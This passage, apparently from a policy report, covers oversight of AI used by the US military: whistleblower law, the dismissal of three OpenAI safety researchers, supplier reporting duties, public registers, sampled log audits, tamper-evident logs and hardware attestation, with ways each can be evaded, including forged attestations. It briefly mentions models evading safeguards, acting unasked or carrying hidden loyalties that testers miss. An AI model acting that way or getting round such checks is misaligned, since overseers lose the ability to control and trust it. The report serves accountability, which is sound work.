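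The commissioners and the tribunal mainly deal with surveillance and other covert methods, so a British air strike that relied on a faulty model would largely fall outside their work.

### Whom an insider may tell

Overseers have to know what to ask for, and often only an insider can tell them. In the United States, an insider's rights depend heavily on their employer.

Intelligence staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent.

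Employees can also take complaints directly to the committees, but they must first get instructions on how to do so securely. The Senate's 2026 bill would require the inspector general to provide these instructions within seven days, so that a director could not block a complaint by withholding them. Wyden welcomed that change but pointed out that the directors would still receive the details of complaints, which may discourage people who fear retaliation. His amendment to add further protections failed by nine votes to eight, although the committee had included some of them in its bills for up to five years.

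Most other civilian federal employees can challenge retaliation before the Merit Systems Protection Board. The day after its ruling on independent agencies, the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal from a board member whom Trump had fired. A president accused of punishing whistleblowers can therefore fire the board members who hear their cases.

A law protects employees of defence contractors who report lawbreaking, gross waste or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They can report to Congress, an inspector general, GAO or certain managers at their own company. The law excludes work for intelligence agencies. A separate law covers that work, but employees generally cannot enforce its protections in court. A company might argue that an other transaction agreement is not a contract covered by the first law.

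People who work on AI without a government contract have the least protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that laws for private employees mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, but many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. California protects some people who warn about AI dangers, but only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies.

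Reporting a fault is particularly hard for an engineer who knows both classified information and trade secrets. Suppose an engineer with a security clearance notices that their company's model keeps overlooking hospitals on a classified network, and remembers that the company found the same fault before release. The engineer cannot describe the classified failures to uncleared safety staff at head office. A federal law lets people disclose trade secrets, such as the earlier finding, to a government official in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and there may be nothing illegal about a faulty model.

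The department's inspector general is probably the best person to tell, because that office can receive classified information and subpoena the company's tests. The engineer might be protected for reporting the danger but still face a lawsuit for handing over the test results. It would be safer to tell the inspector general only that the tests exist and let that office demand them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

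OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 shows that talking to an outside evaluator can be risky even when nothing is classified. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the firings of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 2 October. A week later, OpenAI publicly defended the decision after the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

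OpenAI said it investigated and found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company was no more specific.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. The researchers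 also fear that OpenAI's messages about the firings have discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator something useful, and a company could enforce the rule more strictly because it disliked the result. To judge, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI handled similar breaches. None of these is public, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for raising safety concerns.

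The dismissals are better evidence that permission to talk to an evaluator can be dangerously vague. METR's work on the break-in had depended on access to the company, and on 12 September Sam Altman had said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An employee who reads about the dismissals may now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, or leave out the most useful detail.

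Outsiders know little about models that companies use only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which Balesni co-authored, recommended that companies share information about such models with cleared employees and relevant government agencies. Formal sharing would get this information to the government without depending on one researcher's judgement about what to send.

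### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Employers could not use an agreement signed in advance to force a dispute into private arbitration.

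In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, prefer the amendment because it covers contractors as well as employees. Neither version had become law by 8 December, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill ahead of the final votes.

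A company could reasonably worry that employees would use such a law to reveal valuable secrets over ordinary disagreements about risk. The requirement that the danger be "substantial and specific" limits such disclosures, and federal courts have applied that phrase to government employees for decades.

As introduced, the act would protect an engineer who took a warning to a regulator or other government official, a member of Congress, or someone with authority inside the company. It would probably not have helped Korbak, even if his account is right, because METR is a private nonprofit.

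## Contract duties, public registers and audits

Whistleblower laws help only when someone is willing to take a risk. Congress and the Department of Defense could rely less on whistleblowers if contracts required companies to report faults routinely.

### What suppliers would have to report

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, were promoting the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The Defense Department does not know what its AI suppliers know about their own models, and the bill addresses this gap. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The secretary of defense would have 180 days to issue the detailed rules.

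A covered company would have to describe how it protects its models and who has access to the weights. It would also have to disclose thefts, sabotage, and occasions when a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. The bill sets three time limits:

- Every 90 days, the company must certify that its information is still accurate and complete.
- Within 72 hours of discovering a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, it must report the incident.
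- Within seven days of finding that a vulnerability or a model's worrying conduct is material, it must report that too.

OpenAI published its technical report about six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI's contracts were large enough for the seven-day rule to apply, the department would probably have been entitled to an account much sooner.

That condition could let companies avoid the duty. OpenAI's 2025 award had a $200 million ceiling but began with less than $2 million, so whether the duty applies may depend on which figure the rules use. A developer that reaches the military through an integrator may have no large contract with the department. The rules could address both problems by using the ceiling as the contract's value and requiring integrators to pass the duty on to the developers whose models they use.

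The seven-day limit has another weakness. It starts only when the company finds that a problem is material, so a company that wants more time can put off deciding. Requiring a short preliminary notice when staff first raise a serious concern would be safer, even though some notices would be false alarms.

Reporting would take a large company little time, but it could make staff less candid. An engineer's frank note about a model's behaviour might start a legal deadline, so managers might prefer that nobody wrote such notes. The reports would also give foreign spies another list of suppliers' weaknesses to steal.

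A House proposal would require much less than the Senate bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Ronny Jackson of Texas, would have the department issue voluntary guidance on insider threats. It has no $100 million threshold, so it would reach many small firms that the Senate bill would miss. It would also require an unclassified report to Congress by July 2028. The guidance may help a start-up that doesn't know how to vet its staff, but it wouldn't reveal anything a company wanted to hide.

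### Incidents and model assessments

Suppliers do not see every fault, especially on an air-gapped network, so the department also needs reports from the people who use its systems. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a central programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. No federal programme yet monitors these comprehensively, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

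Incidents would include any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, could foreseeably do so, operates outside its approved limits or performs materially worse than before. Soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report incidents through a protected channel with procedures for handling classified and proprietary information. An engineer with a security clearance who noticed that a model overlooks hospitals could then report the problem without having to show that anyone had broken a law.

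The definition is broad, but it might miss a case like Minab. Staff could report an AI incident if a model repeated the old label on the school, but if an officer read the label in a database and the model never handled it, staff might conclude that no AI system had failed. An investigator often cannot tell which happened until after someone has made a report, so the programme should accept reports about any targeting process that uses AI.

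The draft protects a company from contract penalties based on a good-faith report "alone". An official could therefore penalise the company for the fault it reported and say the report was not the reason. Wiley Rein also warns that companies may hesitate to show the department unfinished models if every weakness must be entered in a central system. The firm advises contractors, but the worry is reasonable. The programme could treat faults found in early tests separately from faults in systems that people already rely on.

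Congress has already passed a third measure, section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, which requires a team led by the department's chief digital and AI officer to develop a common framework for assessing models. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress set no minimum performance standard and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined.

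The framework is not due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. By then the companies will have replaced most of the models in use today. The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems used only for research or testing. A targeting tool used by 40 officers would therefore not count as major, although a chatbot for writing briefing papers easily would. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess these smaller systems, which may be the most consequential. A better test would count a system as major if it had many users or could contribute to someone's death or detention.

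| | Banks–Gillibrand bill | House incident programme | Model assessment framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure it addresses | The department does not know about its suppliers' security problems and misbehaving models | Nobody collects faults that users and engineers notice | Offices judge models by different standards |
| Who must act | Companies with large AI deals | An official chosen by the secretary of defense | A team inside the department |
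| Who receives the information | The department | The department | The department, which briefs committees in Congress |
| Easiest way to evade it | Supply the model through an integrator | Describe the fault as ordinary human error | Keep the system below 500 users or call it research |
| Status | Proposed, as of October 2026 | In the congressional drafts, as of July 2026 | Law since December 2025 |

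The two proposals' prospects depended largely on the annual defence bill, one of the few that Congress passes every year. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee released a text that combined its June version with the version the House passed in July. Negotiators can rewrite or drop anything in the drafts, and the combined text still needed final votes.

Even if Congress passed all of this, the public would learn very little. The reports would go to the department, which buys the models and has its own reasons to avoid embarrassment. Its leaders also openly put speed first. In his January strategy, Hegseth accepted that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (an imperfectly aligned model does not quite do what its users intend). An official who believes this may read a worrying report and decide to carry on. That may sometimes be the right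 decision, but nobody outside the department would know about it.

### What the Brennan Center would change

Toh and Ayoub recommend that agencies publish unclassified summaries of their high-impact national security systems. The summaries would link to procurement records and explain how the agency had managed the risks. Agencies could draw on their secret inventories, so they would mainly have to decide what to leave out.

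Another proposal is to limit waivers, which let an agency use a system that has not met the rules on risk. An agency would need a specific and serious security reason and a plan for meeting the rules, and the waiver would last no more than a year. The time limit is useful because an emergency exception can easily become permanent. An agency could try to evade it by renewing the waiver each year, so somebody outside the programme should have to approve a renewal.

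Another recommendation is that the department negotiate rights to the data it needs for audits before it signs a contract, because a supplier has little reason to grant them once the customer depends on its product. The department neglected this for the F-35 fighter and is still dealing with the consequences. The House of Representatives' version of the new defence bill includes a section on carrying out GAO's recommendations about the aircraft's technical data. For a frontier model, the rights should cover test results, a list of changes in each version and permission to bring in an outside examiner. Companies may charge more for these rights.

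Toh and Ayoub say that commercial secrecy turns Deeks's double black box into a "triple" one. The supply chain is part of the problem. The department gives about half of its other transaction agreements to groups of companies that bid together, and the published records do not always name every member or show how the members divide the money. Government buyers also use resellers, whose records may not identify the developer. A summary that named only the company on the contract could therefore leave out the model's developer.

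### A sample register entry

A public register could require each entry to name every organisation in the chain. The example below covers the invented system that analysts use to summarise reports on a foreign port with a frontier model. It lists the six powers over an AI system separately, because naming a supplier does not show what the supplier controls.

| Field | Sample entry | Could it reveal an operational secret? |
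|---|---|---|
| Agency | Department of Defense | No. Naming the headquarters could reveal which region the system covers, so the entry leaves it out |
| Suppliers | Company A (integrator), Company B (developer), Company C (cloud) | Rarely, since the department announces many such deals. A small specialist firm might reveal a secret capability |
| General function | Summarises intelligence reports for analysts; does not rank or select targets | No. The port, the sources and the subject of the reports would |
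| Legal basis | The statute and directives that authorise the work, and any limits in the contract | Usually not, unless the legal authority is specific to covert operations |
| Who owns the weights | Company B | No |
| Who hosts the model | Company C, on a classified network | No, provided the entry omits the location |
| Who can change it | Company B writes updates; the department approves them | No. Exact update dates might help an attacker |
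| Who can see requests | The department, and Company A's cleared staff during repairs | Slightly, because a spy would learn which company's staff to approach |
| Who can stop it | The department or Company C | Slightly, because an attacker would learn whose systems to disrupt |
| Who acts on the results | The commander who receives the summary | No, if the entry gives only the role |
| Responsible overseer | The department's inspector general | No |

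The riskiest fields to publish are those showing who can see requests and who can stop the service. But a foreign intelligence agency will already assume that cleared staff at well-known suppliers are worth recruiting, and the entry would add little to that. Citizens would learn from it whether a company can monitor the military's use of its model. The lawsuit over Claude Gov has already made much the same information public for one real system.

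Detailed test results can be too sensitive for a public register. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's tools correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good conditions and 30% in snow, while soldiers managed 84%. Citizens have good reason to want those figures, but an enemy could use current ones to decide when to move its tanks. The register could state that independent testers had examined the system and whether it met the department's standard. The conditions in which it fails could be kept in a classified report.

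A more general objection is that entries that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. If the department registered five systems for analysing underwater sound in one month, a rival navy might guess that a new programme had begun. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing entries in batches after a delay, as they already do with defence contracts. They could also merge entries that are sensitive only when read together. For a programme whose existence is secret, officials would send the full entry to the intelligence or armed services committees and publish only the total number of such entries. If the total rose sharply, legislators could ask whether officials were hiding ordinary systems among the secret ones.

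Congress would need to require the register by law, since the department has not chosen to publish its inventories. Keeping the register would cost very little compared with the contracts. Officials could most easily evade the requirement by using a description vague enough to fit anything, such as "decision support". They might also register a harmless version of a system and omit the one used in combat, or fail to update the entry after the supplier's role changed. An inspector general could catch some of this by choosing systems at random and comparing each with its entry.

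The register should also show deletions, which the procurement database did not do for the Project Maven contracts. When officials withdraw an entry, the register could still list a number, a date and the legal ground for the withdrawal.

The families in Minab could have learned from a register which companies supplied the targeting system and which inspector to ask. But none of these measures would have shown them why the missiles hit the school. Somebody has to read the system's logs to find out what happened in a particular case.

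### Auditing a sample of uses

A use log records who sent each request, when, what the model returned and which version was running. An auditor can check a random sample of these records, rather than read millions of requests, to find out whether users follow the rules. Such checks can catch an authorised user doing something forbidden with a system that works properly, a failure that supplier reports and registers don't show.

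Suppose one use in 1,000 breaks a rule, and an auditor picks 3,000 uses at random. Each has a 99.9% chance of being innocent, so the chance that all of them are is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

A sample of 3,000 uses is about as informative for a system with 50 million requests as for one with half a million. One person could check the sample in about six weeks at five minutes per use. If each check takes an hour because the auditor has to read the underlying intelligence, the same sample takes a year and a half.

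An audit can find no breaches even when a system has thousands of them. If the auditor finds none, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, but a rate just below that would still mean almost 20,000 breaches in a system with 20 million requests. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the sample has only a 26% chance of including a breach, and the auditor would need to check about 30,000 uses to raise that chance to 95%.

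The calculation also assumes that the log contains the breaches and that the auditor recognises them. If either assumption fails, the audit quickly becomes less useful.

| Share of breaches in the log | Share of those that the auditor recognises | Chance that 3,000 uses reveal at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 95% |
| All | Half | 78% |
| Half | Half | 53% |
| One in ten | All | 26% |
| None | All | 0% |

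Missing records matter most when breaches are more likely to be missing than innocent uses, for example because a user who plans to break a rule switches to a system without a log. If a fault instead deletes half the log at random, breaches and innocent uses disappear in equal proportion and the sample works as well as before.

Toh and Ayoub describe a September 2025 Army memo warning that the Army could not control what users did or saw in a battlefield communications system developed by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. Reuters reported that the system also kept no log of users' actions. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately, but before then an auditor would have had no record of those actions to sample.

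A breach can be hard to recognise even in a perfect log. For example, the log might record a request to show everywhere a phone has been. OpenAI's March wording appears to forbid this if the phone's owner is American and officials are tracking that person deliberately. But the log may contain only the phone's identifying number, so the auditor would need another database to find out who owns it. If a secret legal opinion defines "tracking" narrowly, the auditor may also apply that opinion correctly and report no breaches.

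Some breaches are visible only across many requests. An agency could build a profile of a whole city from thousands of searches, each with a plausible foreign intelligence purpose. AI agents make this easier because a single instruction can set off hundreds of searches. Auditors should therefore sample whole tasks as well as single requests, and look at everything a user or agent did over a week. They should also take extra samples from small units that do dangerous work. A simple random sample of 3,000 requests from 10 million would probably miss a targeting cell that made only 300 of them.

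Audits of this kind have uncovered serious misuse in a classified programme. The FBI can search some communications collected under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and Justice Department staff review records of those searches. In 2023 the government released a redacted court opinion reporting that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches. The bureau had already tightened its procedures, and its searches for Americans' information fell sharply. The auditors had a log of the searches, a written rule to check them against and a court that could demand changes. The public learned of the misuse without learning whom the FBI was investigating.

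### Who would do the audit

A cleared auditor is an independent examiner with the security clearance needed to inspect a classified system. The auditor could work for an inspector general, GAO or a private firm. To be useful, the auditor must also be able to read the developer's confidential records.

The developer would have to prepare those records before anything went wrong. Stix and colleagues recommend that a company document a model's capabilities, test results and safety measures before using it internally. They suggest that a government might offer better security or access to energy in return for this information. A military customer could simply refuse to buy a model without the documents.

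Audits increase the number of people who know a secret, and a security clearance does not guarantee that they will keep it. Edward Snowden had a clearance and worked for a contractor when he leaked classified documents. A small permanent team that reads the logs inside the secure facility would be safer than a different firm every year, though it may become too friendly with the people it checks.

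Keeping auditors independent is more difficult, because the executive branch decides who gets a security clearance. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that outside bodies generally cannot review the merits of that decision. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. A judge struck the order down two months later, but an auditor who lost access for that long could miss important events. A statute could give auditors a fixed term and require the department to tell Congress immediately if it suspended an auditor.

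Private auditors may also depend on the companies they examine. Toh and Ayoub report that the department relied on Scale AI, one of its suppliers, to develop a framework for testing language models. They compare this with the aviation regulator's decision to let Boeing check some of its own work, which experts believe contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes. The department should choose and pay the auditor, and bar it from selling other services to the developer for some years.

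For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which measures would most improve AI security. Better protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance, and sharing information about incidents came second. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells audits, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendations. Independent reviewers at RAND, the research organisation that helped to produce the paper, checked it for bias. The ranking measures expert opinion, not whether audits prevent misuse, and the experts were mainly concerned with protecting models from theft and attack.

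After each review, auditors could publish a short summary of how many uses they sampled, how many broke a rule, whether records were missing and whether officials refused them anything. The department could evade the audit by approving only narrow questions or taking months to grant access. Publishing a list of refusals would discourage those tactics, and the contract could set a deadline for access and treat a missed deadline as a refusal.

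### Logs that reveal tampering

Auditors also need to know that nobody edited the log before they arrived. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable by using a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. If someone alters a single letter of the data, the hash changes completely. The log works in four steps:

1. The system records a request and calculates its hash.
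2. It includes that hash in the next record before calculating the next hash, so each record depends on all the earlier ones.
3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the unit, such as the inspector general.
4. An auditor later recalculates the hashes and compares the results with the inspector general's copies.

If an officer deletes a record from last Tuesday, every hash after it changes and no longer matches the inspector general's copies. To hide the deletion, the officer would have to change those copies too. The inspector general can keep the hashes without seeing the requests, because nobody can practically work out a long record from its hash. The technique is well established. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required new website security certificates to appear in public logs that work in a similar way.

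Such a log proves that nobody has changed the records since the outside party received the hash, but not that the records were true or complete to begin with. An officer could type a false purpose for a search, and the log would preserve it. A unit could also switch off logging for an hour, although numbering the requests and recording the time would make the gap easier to notice.

The department would have to require the log in its contracts, and the integrator would usually have to build it, since all requests pass through the integrator's interface. Logging takes little computing power. The main drawback is that a full log lists everything analysts wanted to know, which would be valuable to a foreign spy. The log should therefore stay on the same classified network as the system, under separate control, and the department should delete old records once auditors have had a fair chance to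 examine them.

### Proving which model was running

After a mistake, investigators need to know which version of the model was in use. The company's own records may be wrong, and a company facing a lawsuit has a reason to blame a different version. Cryptographic attestation instead gives investigators a record signed by the hardware.

It relies on confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a hash of what was loaded, which can include the model's weights, filters and standing instructions. It signs this hash with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. An auditor compares the hash with that of the version the department tested and approved.

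In the earlier example, the summaries stopped mentioning one of the port's terminals. If the signed statements show that the model, the filters and the instructions had not changed, the investigator can examine the link with the database next. The same evidence could help a court decide whether a model met the government's specifications.

Confidential computing could also let two parties test a model without showing each other their secrets. *Attestable Audits* (Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which a developer supplies the weights and an examiner supplies the test questions. The test runs inside the protected area, and the hardware signs a statement that links the result to that model and that test. A military examiner could use this method to test a model on classified questions that the developer must not see. The prototype shows that the method works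 on a model much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but not how well it would work on those.

Attestation proves only that a certain program was running on a certain machine. An approved model passes even if it is faulty or has a hidden loyalty that the testers missed. The signature also does not cover the accuracy of the reports that analysts fed into the model, or what a commander did with the summary. A unit could run an unapproved model on another machine and leave the approved one switched on. Auditors can look for this by checking which machines are connected to the network and whether every result in an operational file has a matching record in the log.

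The developer would have to supply the hash of each version, and the cloud firm would need suitable chips. Updates would take longer because the department would have to approve each new hash before the model could run. The delay is reasonable for a targeting system, though the department should have a quick procedure for urgent security repairs.

Gekker and colleagues found that experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures, mainly for protecting weights and other sensitive components. But the hardware is not yet fully reliable. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company announced TEE.fail, an attack on protected areas in recent Intel and AMD processors. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they could extract secret keys and forge attestations. They also showed that an attacker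 could make a program appear to be running on Nvidia's protected AI chips when it was not.

Intel and AMD do not promise to defend against someone who can tamper with the machine itself. That limit is reasonable when a company rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers. It is more serious in an audit of a classified system, because the department and its cloud supplier control the building and may themselves be under investigation. Gekker and colleagues' experts also wanted tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, but engineers have yet to design it. Until better hardware exists, an auditor should be able to inspect the machines without warning, seal them and compare their signed statements with purchase records and the developer's list of versions.
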